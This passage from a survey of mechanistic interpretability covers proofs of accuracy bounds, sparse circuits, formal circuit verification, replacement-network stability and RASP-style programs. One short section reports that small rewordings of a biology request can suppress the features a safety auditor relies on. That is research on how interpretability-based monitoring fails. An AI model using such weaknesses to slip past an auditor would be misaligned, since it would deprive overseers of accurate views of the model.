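The sub-cubic proofs also save time by finding the minimum of each part of the score separately, but this can combine values that never occur together. Suppose one part is 0 when the last number is small and 10 when it is large, while another part is 0 and −10 in the same cases. The two parts always add up to 0, but their separate minimums add up to −10. The same problem arises when each term of an additive model gets its own copy of a shared feature. Gross and colleagues reduce the problem in their proofs by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the minimums.

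The table gives averages over the 151 models. "Unexplained dimensions" counts the values that the computation has to fill in because the interpretation doesn't predict them.

| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.349 |
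| Attention table reduced to its main patterns | 2²² | 2¹² | 0.675 |
| The same, with a faster bound on the remainder | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 0.316 |

Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, and Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs seem to require understanding. The link is partly true by construction, because proof length and the number of unexplained dimensions both measure how much the computation has to enumerate. A better test compares models under the same type of proof. Models whose attention table was closer to a single pattern received higher bounds, and in the clearest case closeness accounted for 41% of the variation. The proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into how the models work.

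### Small errors with large worst cases

The last row of the table has a low bound because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and removing the main patterns from each leaves remainders that look like random noise. In the model they studied most closely, multiplying these remainders together changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the remainders have little effect.

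But multiplying out the matrices is the work that a shorter proof has to avoid. Cheaper methods give valid limits on the same quantity, but much looser ones:

| Method | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and inspect the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply three, then bound the last product row by row | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the greatest stretch each matrix can cause | 43 |
| Bound every product row by row, using each weight once | 97 |
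| Multiply together the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

Replacing the limit of 5.67 with the limit of 97 lowered the accuracy proved for this model from 64% to 29%. A limit of 2,732 is useless because it is several times the range of attention scores.

The limits grow because a worst-case calculation has to assume that the errors in each matrix line up with those in the next in the most harmful way. If we add 32 errors, each randomly +1 or −1, the total is typically about 6 in size, but it could be 32. Multiplying these four matrices involves three such sums in a row, so the worst case can be roughly 180 times the typical one.

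A short proof would need to explain why the errors don't line up, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no such explanation is short enough for a person to understand. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with guarantees about the typical case, as ARC does in its mechanistic estimates. They also found no way to bound the OV table without multiplying it out, which limits how short their proofs can be.

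### Comparing explanations by the bounds they yield

If a better explanation allows a better proof, bounds can help settle disagreements about how a network works. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Each network they studied is given two shuffles of five objects and must output the single shuffle, out of 120, that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no attention.

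Two groups had already explained such networks in different ways. In 2023, Chughtai and others argued that the networks represent shuffles as matrices and multiply them, but did not explain how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication. In 2024, Stander and others argued that each neuron detects a family of shuffles, such as those that move object 2 to position 5. The neuron's two inputs cancel when the combined shuffle belongs to the family. Otherwise the neuron activates and raises the scores of shuffles outside the family.

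Wu and colleagues also found that, in the simplest case, five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space represent the five objects, and each shuffle permutes these vectors. The network has neurons for all 25 ordered pairs of vectors, and these neurons all use the same additional direction. If this description were exact, the right answer would lead by the same amount on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so one run of the network would be enough to measure that lead.

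They turned this explanation and the 2024 one into programs that compute a lower bound on accuracy. Each program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds a lower bound on the right answer's lead in the idealised network.
3. It finds an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the difference, since the real network must be right on those.

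On 100 trained networks, brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, and the program based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. The lower bound on accuracy proved using the new explanation was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half, with an average of 50.4%. The bound from the 2024 explanation was always 0%, which is trivially true.

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of them didn't fit the new explanation, either because some pairs of vectors were missing or because the additional direction varied between neurons. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%, which accounts for the whole overall average, so the program had given the 45 a bound of zero.

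A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but Wu and colleagues warn that a low one is only weak evidence against it. They had to translate the informal 2024 explanation into a program, and they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions in doing so. They also prove that a neuron's input weights fit their description if and only if the weights fit both of the earlier descriptions. The earlier researchers had described individual neurons correctly but left out how the neurons work together.

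Experiments that intervene on a network have the opposite weakness, because a wrong explanation can pass them, as happened with alignment maps. Stander and others had supported their explanation by changing the network's internal values and measuring how its output changed. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results still appeared to support it.

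### Modular addition as numerical integration

In the max-of-four models, softmax is the only nonlinear step. Most transformers also contain MLPs, which are layers of neurons like those in an ordinary network, and their nonlinearities are harder to summarise. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied an MLP in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. They fixed the attention weights in advance, so the nonlinear computation happens in the MLP's 512 ReLU neurons.

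Earlier researchers had found that the network represents the numbers a and b as angles. They had also found what the MLP receives and produces, but only by running it on every input. Roughly, it receives the cosine and sine of k(a + b)/2, for a few values of k, and produces the cosine and sine of k(a + b). The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right remainder.

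Yip and colleagues explained how the neurons double the angle. Each neuron has its own offset φ. It computes ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) and multiplies the result by about cos(kc + 2φ) to get its contribution to answer c. The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. The curve gives the rectangle's height, and the neuron's weights give its width.

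This explanation allows a single error bound that holds for all a, b and c. The relevant curve is never steeper than 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles limit how far their total area can be from the true integral. Computing this limit takes one pass through the neurons. For the four main values of k in one network, the proved bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was 3% to 5%.

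The proved error is so much larger because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues don't know a fast way to calculate how much they cancel. The result also concerns the MLP's error, not the network's accuracy. For any single k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so a proved error of 50% does not establish that the right answer scores highest.

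The integral also does not fully describe the network. It implies that the scores shrink towards zero for some pairs of numbers, because averaging the two angles multiplies the signal by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. A formula without this factor fits the trained network's scores better, accounting for 98% of their variation, compared with 86% with it. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker signal in the same neurons at twice the main frequency, which supports the right answer when the main signal fades.

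### From hand-written proofs to language models

In each of these studies, researchers had to work out by hand how a small network operates and then write a proof to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, judged several interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science and considered compact proofs promising, partly because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. (Jaburi also co-wrote the study of shuffles.) But they said that getting informative bounds for much larger models with this method was still an open problem.

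*Interactions between crosscoder features* (June 2026) proposes a way to automate the proofs. A crosscoder is a replacement network that describes a model's activity in many layers at once, using one shared list of features. The researchers trained crosscoders mainly on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Their proof would bound the model's prediction error on a fixed set of texts, so its declared domain is that set, not all possible text.

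The proof limits the error one layer at a time, in order. Each layer's limit is the previous layer's limit multiplied by the most that this layer can stretch a difference, plus any new error the layer introduces. Structureless error therefore compounds here too. For example, if each of four layers could triple a difference, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 0.81 before counting any new error.

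In an MLP layer, new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature were active. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts on average for 30% of the total feature strength at a neuron. Penalising the other features during training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's error in reconstructing the model's activity, and to 80% with a 20% increase in that error. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the model's second layer, a penalised crosscoder retained 63% of its original performance, compared with 10% for a standard one.

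The researchers report that their bounds are non-vacuous for a single MLP layer, but not for the whole model. They have not yet extended the proof to attention or to layer normalisation, a step that rescales activity between layers. The crosscoders are another obstacle because they describe some layers poorly. Replacing the model's activity with a crosscoder's description of it preserved over 90% of the relevant performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

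## Sparse circuits, tested by ablation and by proof

Crosscoders leave a gap between the network people read and the model they want to understand. Weight-sparse training avoids this gap by simplifying the model itself. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trains transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero, then traces the remaining connections.

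### Training with few connections

The transformers learned to predict the next token of Python code. After every training step, the procedure kept only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of weights kept fell from 100% over the first half of training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A transformer's layers pass information through a shared list of numbers, called channels, and each neuron in a sparse model can read from or write to only a few of them. An ordinary, or dense, model can spread one concept over many neurons and channels. Sparse weights discourage this because spreading a concept takes more connections, and a sparse model has few.

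Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. A circuit is made of nodes, each of which is a single neuron, an attention channel or a point where a layer reads or writes a channel. The search learns an on-or-off switch for every node, and penalises both wrong answers and the number of nodes left on. A node that is off is fixed at its average value over the training data.

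Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. In the reverse test, ablating only the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact made performance on the task collapse.

### Two circuits traced by hand

The researchers then worked out by hand how three of the circuits operate, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges (nonzero weights), and it works in two steps:

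- In the first layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key, so it looks back at the opening mark. It uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses 9 of them. The neurons and channels may do other things on other code. Only some of the circuit's nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data.

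Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head attends equally to every earlier token, which averages a signal that marks open brackets. A second head compares this average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 on an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the circuit closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, so the circuit wrongly closes it with one bracket.

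When Gao and colleagues gave the complete model long nested lists, it made this mistake. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability made errors on the long lists too. This is better evidence than the ablation tests, because the circuit predicted how the whole model would behave on a kind of input the search had not used. The description is still incomplete. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers simplified the circuit by removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate.

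### What sparsity costs

A weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Much of the difference arises because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, while a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce this difference but not eliminate it, and they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

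Removing more weights from a model of fixed size also directly worsens its predictions, though it makes the circuits smaller. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes both the loss in performance and the size limit as unsolved. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls the need for special training a downside that the team accepts because the training makes the circuits so clean.

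One way to extend this approach to existing models is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states at each layer. In a first test, Gao and colleagues changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

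In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix of a trained dense model as the product of two sparse ones. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. After they fine-tuned the nonzero entries, the model's loss was 3.44. A model with the same number of nonzero weights, trained to be sparse from the start, reached 3.45 using over 100 times as much text. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size. On the other two, ablating the circuit found in the sparsely trained model did little or no harm to its performance, so the search had missed whatever the model relied on.

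Both models in this comparison kept about a third of their weights, so it provides little evidence about training with 1 weight in 1,000. The factored model is also only an approximation of GPT-2. Its loss was 3.90 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then trained it to predict text well, which doesn't guarantee that it does so the way GPT-2 does.

### When a single weight matters

A circuit describes what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may serve other tasks as well. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe single weights over all the text a model handles. Their method has three steps:

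1. It sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most.
2. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules, as short Python functions, for when the weight matters.
3. It tests each rule by switching the weight on only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't.

A good rule restores at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. It must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always applies would restore all the lost performance without explaining anything. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the rule "the token is *import* or *from*" restored 100% and 0%, respectively.

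The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a good rule, first on the text used to write the rules and then on ten samples of new text, counting only weights that passed reliably.

| Model | Same text | New text, reliably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

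On the original text, a dense model seems to have a fair number of readable weights, but almost none of them remain readable when retested on the new text. Many of the readable weights in the sparse models pass the retest, but most of the nonzero weights in these models still have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but this is true only because they count the parameters that are zero.

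A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. The rules are also based only on nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight that tracks, for example, whether a string is still open. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifts the percentages by up to about 30 points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

### What ablation leaves open

An ablation test runs the model on a sample of inputs and gives each node outside the circuit one replacement value. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit that passes might fail on other inputs or with other values. They found it much harder to satisfy causal scrubbing, a stricter test which requires that an irrelevant node can take any value it had during training.

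Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found that the gap matters in practice. He trained small two-layer models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, clearly on two of three tasks and less clearly on the third. But he also found several signs that the circuits misdescribed the models.

First, the search could find circuits for things the model doesn't do. In the real task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", and a circuit of about 10 nodes was enough. Drori then searched for a circuit that outputs "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy.

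Second, some parts of the model play different roles in the circuit than in the full model. One attention head attends back to the name in the full model but attends equally to every word in the circuit, where it gets the right answer only because the remaining nodes respond to nothing but names. Another node detects questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun should match the first name. But every sentence used in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of Drori's 100 search runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these found only the second rule, which gives the wrong answer whenever both names have the same gender. The full model is right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't be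 relying on that rule.

Drori replaced missing nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. He chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. The pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. OpenAI's circuits may therefore have fewer of these faults, and successful predictions support the bracket circuit. Drori blames the search for the faults and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

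A commenter on the post suggested that such circuits arise because a search with thousands of nodes to choose from can remove a set whose effects happen to cancel in a way that produces the wanted answer. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate and which to leave running, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination. But an adversary can try only some of the combinations, which is why a verifier is useful.

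### Proving that a circuit agrees with the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with continuous ranges. They define two guarantees, both with a tolerance δ:

- A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the model's for every input in a region, such as all images within a small distance of some chosen images. The nodes outside the circuit have fixed replacement values.
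- A circuit is patching-robust if its output on each chosen input stays within δ of the model's, whichever values the outside nodes take from among those that inputs in a region can produce.

Suppose a model reads one number x and outputs h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1). Someone claims that h₁ alone is the circuit and replaces h₂ with 0. The circuit and the model give the same output on the test inputs 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. But with a tolerance of δ = 0.1 and a region from 0 to 1.2, the claim is false, because at x = 1.2 the model outputs 1.4 and the circuit outputs 1.2. The circuit isn't patching-robust either. Over the region, h₂ ranges from 0 to 0.2, so patching it at x = 0.5 can raise the circuit's output to 0.7, while the model outputs 0.5. If the region ends at 1.05, both guarantees hold.

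A verifier normally analyses one network, but these claims involve two, so Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. For input-robustness, both halves receive the same input. For patching-robustness, the circuit receives a chosen input, while the full model receives any input in the region and passes the values of the nodes outside the circuit to the circuit. In both cases the verifier tries to prove that the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's.

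The greedy search for input features then works for components too, removing each one only if the guarantee still holds. The researchers compared this with the same search using sampled inputs to test each removal instead, on 100 batches of images per dataset. The components were single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets, which include TaxiNet, a set of images taken from a taxiing aircraft.

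| Dataset | Size, sampled | Share that held over the region | Size, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits hold over the whole region by construction. On average, they needed at most about three more components than the sampled circuits, so the sampled ones were mostly missing a few important parts. The sampled searches took under a second.

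The results for replacement values were similar. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of the circuits found by setting outside nodes to zero were patching-robust, compared with 33% to 63% of those found using average values, so neither convention reliably produces patching-robust circuits. The proved circuits were about the same size as the others, and slightly smaller on MNIST, but each took about an hour and a half to find on CIFAR-10.

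### Four grades of minimality

Adding a feature to a sufficient explanation never spoils it, but adding a component to a faithful circuit can. An example adapted from Hadad and colleagues has six components that read two binary inputs, and the model combines them with XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

The duplicates cancel, so the model computes x₂. The component v₁ does this alone, but v₁ and v₂ together compute x₁ XOR x₂, which is wrong. "Minimal" can therefore mean four different things:

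| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some one component breaks the circuit | all six components |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally-minimal | no faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ |

Checking components one at a time can miss a smaller correct circuit. In the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃, removing either v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which is correct by itself.

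Stronger grades of minimality take more verifier calls. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit with a number of calls that grows logarithmically with the number of components. A search that keeps trying to remove components until no more can be removed finds a locally minimal circuit, but the number of calls can grow quadratically.

Hadad and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, one greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit when the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust. The region for replacement values must contain the region for inputs, and every combination of node values taken from different inputs must be one that a single input can produce. One pass is enough because, roughly, a circuit that works for all values of the outside nodes still works when one of those nodes rejoins it and computes its own value. The second condition is demanding because neurons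 that read the same input tend to vary together.

To find the smallest faithful circuit, the researchers look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set found so far is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. If the verifier can prove that this collection is faithful, it is cardinally minimal, meaning that no faithful circuit has fewer components. The researchers searched for blocking sets of up to three components, and in some runs the greedy circuit already matched the lower bound.

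These proofs cover small image classifiers and small changes to chosen images. Transformers are still very hard to verify, and checking a version of the quotation-mark circuit with a solver required rebuilding the transformer first. The proofs also guarantee only that the circuit agrees with the model, so a person still has to work out what the circuit computes.

### How far replacement networks depart from the model

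Everything in a circuit of this kind belongs to the model, so once the guarantee holds, a description of the circuit describes part of the model's own calculation. For large language models, researchers more often explain the model by the active features of a replacement network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder (which imitates the output of an MLP layer). (This may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as autoencoder features.)

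Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether such explanations stay the same when a sentence is reworded. They compared the 20 most active features for a sentence with the 20 most active for a paraphrase. The overlap score is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, so two lists that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the average overlap across layers for sparse autoencoders.

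| Model | One synonym | All earlier content words | Full rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In GPT-2, about 11 of the 20 features remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, and four or five remained after a full rewording. In Gemma 2, 17 or 18 remained after one synonym replacement, so the paper's statement that minor changes flip the dominant features in all five families is too strong for that model. Transcoders also lost features, fewer than the autoencoder did in GPT-2 but more than it did in Gemma 2.

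The paper's main example is a request for instructions on how to "culture a sample" with equipment bought online. Initially, four of the eight most active features concern biology. The researchers considered small wording changes, such as "someone" to "somebody", and searched the region of internal states around these paraphrases for one that suppresses the biology features. They found a state in which all four dropped out of the top eight, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have missed the danger. But this state is a blend of the states that paraphrases produce, so it may not correspond to any real sentence.

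Ladner and Althoff also certify how closely the replacement network imitates the model, because a replacement whose features never changed would score a perfect overlap and explain nothing. As in the siamese encoding, they join the two into one network, which here outputs the difference between a layer's result and its imitation. A verifier then proves that no entry of this difference exceeds some δ for any internal state in a region around the sentence. Attacks that search for large differences give a lower bound on the smallest possible δ.

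For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved δ was below 1. That is not negligible, because rewording a sentence changes the model's internal state by similar amounts. In later layers, the proved bound and the largest difference found by attacks both grew, so loose bounds alone can't explain the increase. Transcoders were generally further from the model than autoencoders, which only have to reproduce their input.

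Training can narrow the gap. Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of the error region that the verifier computes. The proved bound fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. But the explanations remained unstable. Of the 20 most active features, the verifier could prove that only two or three would stay in the top 20 throughout the region.

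They attribute this to the model, which changes its next-token prediction on 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. A faithful replacement should change when the model's calculation does, so some of the instability may accurately reflect changes in the model. We can't tell how much from the 21% figure, because a model's internal state can change a lot without changing its top prediction, and because features that the verifier couldn't prove stable may still be stable.

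Each certificate also applies to only one layer, and covers a box of internal states built from examples at that layer. Nobody has shown that every paraphrase stays inside these boxes from one layer to the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box was about five times too small to link the certificates into a proof for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff add that a replacement network can imitate a layer closely and still have no feature for something dangerous, so an auditor reading its features would miss it.

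## Transformers as programs with known operations

If every part of a transformer carried out an operation with a known meaning, a circuit would already be a program, and it would be easier to work out what it computes. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP, a small programming language for this purpose.

### Reversing and counting in RASP

A RASP program turns a sequence into another sequence of the same length. It starts with the input tokens and their positions, numbered from 0, and combines them using three kinds of operation:

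| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| elementwise | applies a function at each position separately | MLP layer |
| select | compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition | attention pattern (queries and keys) |
| aggregate | averages the values at the marked positions | attention output (values) |

Two lines are enough to reverse a sequence:

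```
opposite = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
backwards = aggregate(opposite, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", the length is 3, so position 0 selects position 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 and receives "y". Position 1 selects itself and position 2 selects position 0, so the output is "yeh".

Counting how often each token occurs also takes two lines:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
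```

For "abbc", the result is 1, 2, 2, 1. selector_width counts the marked positions. A transformer has to count indirectly because attention can only average. If the input begins with a start marker, each position can attend equally to the marker and to every matching token, reading a 1 from the marker and a 0 from the rest. At a "b" in "abbc", the average of one 1 and two 0s is 1/3. The MLP then computes 1 ÷ (1/3) − 1 = 2.

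RASP has no loops that depend on the input, so the longest chain of operations in a program limits how many layers a transformer needs to run it. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best ones exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven. But the trained attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task, counting with a start marker. The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, yet one-layer transformers reached 99.0%, apparently by counting each token instead of comparing tokens with each other. A short program for a task is therefore weak evidence that a trained transformer runs that program.

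### Compiling a program into weights

One way to know which program a transformer runs is to write its weights directly. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that does this in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are limited.
3. It translates each operation into an attention head or an MLP.
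4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own channels.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The program is the correct explanation of the resulting network, apart from small approximations. Softmax, for example, never gives a position exactly zero attention, so Tracr scales up the scores until unselected positions get almost none. Researchers can test an interpretability method by running it on the network and comparing the result with the program.

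Tracr can also produce training data for a model that recovers RASP code from compiled weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained such a model in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. Their model reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of its outputs computed the same function as the original program.

These scores may not carry over to ordinary transformers, because most compiled weights are zero and no two variables share a channel. Lindner and colleagues therefore call success on compiled models a "minimum bar" for a method.

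They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a single matrix that compresses the shared channels into fewer dimensions. A model that computes the fraction of earlier tokens equal to "x" went from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse. A compressed sorting model stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compiled model had stored each token's target position as a choice among separate channels, while the compressed one stored it as a single number. Training had changed how the model worked, even though it kept every other weight fixed and penalised departures from the original, so the program no longer described the model exactly.

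### Realistic networks with known circuits

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a new transformer to follow a known circuit. During training, they make matching swaps of internal values in the network and the circuit, as in causal abstraction, and penalise any difference between their outputs.

This alone does not stop other parts of the network from affecting the output. For example, two spare nodes might add x and −x. These cancel, so the network passes every test of the circuit's nodes, but changing either spare node alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the values of spare nodes and penalise any effect. They trained their main models until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on validation data. This still tests only samples, and they note that spare nodes may affect the output on inputs outside the task.

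The benchmark contains 86 such networks. Of these, 85 follow compiled RASP programs, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2. The networks' weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than the weights Tracr produces.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods of finding circuits, using 16 of the networks and the GPT-2 circuit. ACDC, which tests connections by ablating them, clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing that learns which nodes to keep. An earlier comparison of the two had been much less clear. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, did poorly, but a variant based on integrated gradients did nearly as well as ACDC. Each network performs only one small task, so the benchmark cannot show how well these methods work when many tasks share the same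 components.

### Training a network that converts into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, let training find the program but restrict the transformer so that it always converts into code:

- Every variable has its own channels, as in Tracr.
- Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A learned table states which key value each query value matches.
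- A head either copies from the nearest matching position or adds up numbers from all of them.
- Each MLP reads a few variables, usually two, and acts as a lookup table.

Gradient descent cannot choose directly between discrete options, so training begins with weighted mixtures of them and gradually forces each mixture towards a single option. A fixed procedure then translates the resulting discrete network into Python. The code computes the same function as the network on every input the network accepts, so it is a faithful explanation by construction.

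On short inputs, these Transformer Programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks. On the other two, they reached 98.4% for counting how many distinct tokens occur as often as a given token, and 75.7% for listing tokens by frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap grew to over 50 percentage points with the longest sequences and largest vocabularies tested. But the Transformer Program was better at finding names in news articles, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed names and false alarms) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer.

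Learned programs are often much longer than those a person would write. Four lines of RASP can sort distinct numbers, while one learned sorting program has about 300 lines, not counting its final table of weights. Many of its rules are piecemeal. For example, one head looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones.

The variables in the program for news articles are also hard to name. The program sorts words into learned groups, and a location becomes more likely after a word from a group that includes "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match". Another group contains "Akram" along with "Toronto", "Baltimore" and "Boston". The code shows exactly how the network uses these groups, but labelling them "prepositions" and "cities" would misdescribe them, just as a wrong name misdescribes a concept unit.

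*Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a later architecture of this kind, the Discrete Transformer.

### What the code adds to a check

Faithful code can still give wrong answers. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, tested this on nine tasks. They counted an answer as right only if every symbol was right. They searched for errors with the Z3 solver and accepted a counterexample only if the extracted code also got it wrong. They then changed the training data for several tasks, and in some cases the size of the network. The table shows the best network for each of six tasks.

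| Task | Symbols right | Whole answers right | Whole answers after changes | Errors found after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 100% | 100% | 100% | none in 335,922 inputs |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | none in 19,530 inputs |
| Double counting | 98.4% | 97.5% | 100% | none up to seven values |
| Listing by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% | 57.6% | yes |
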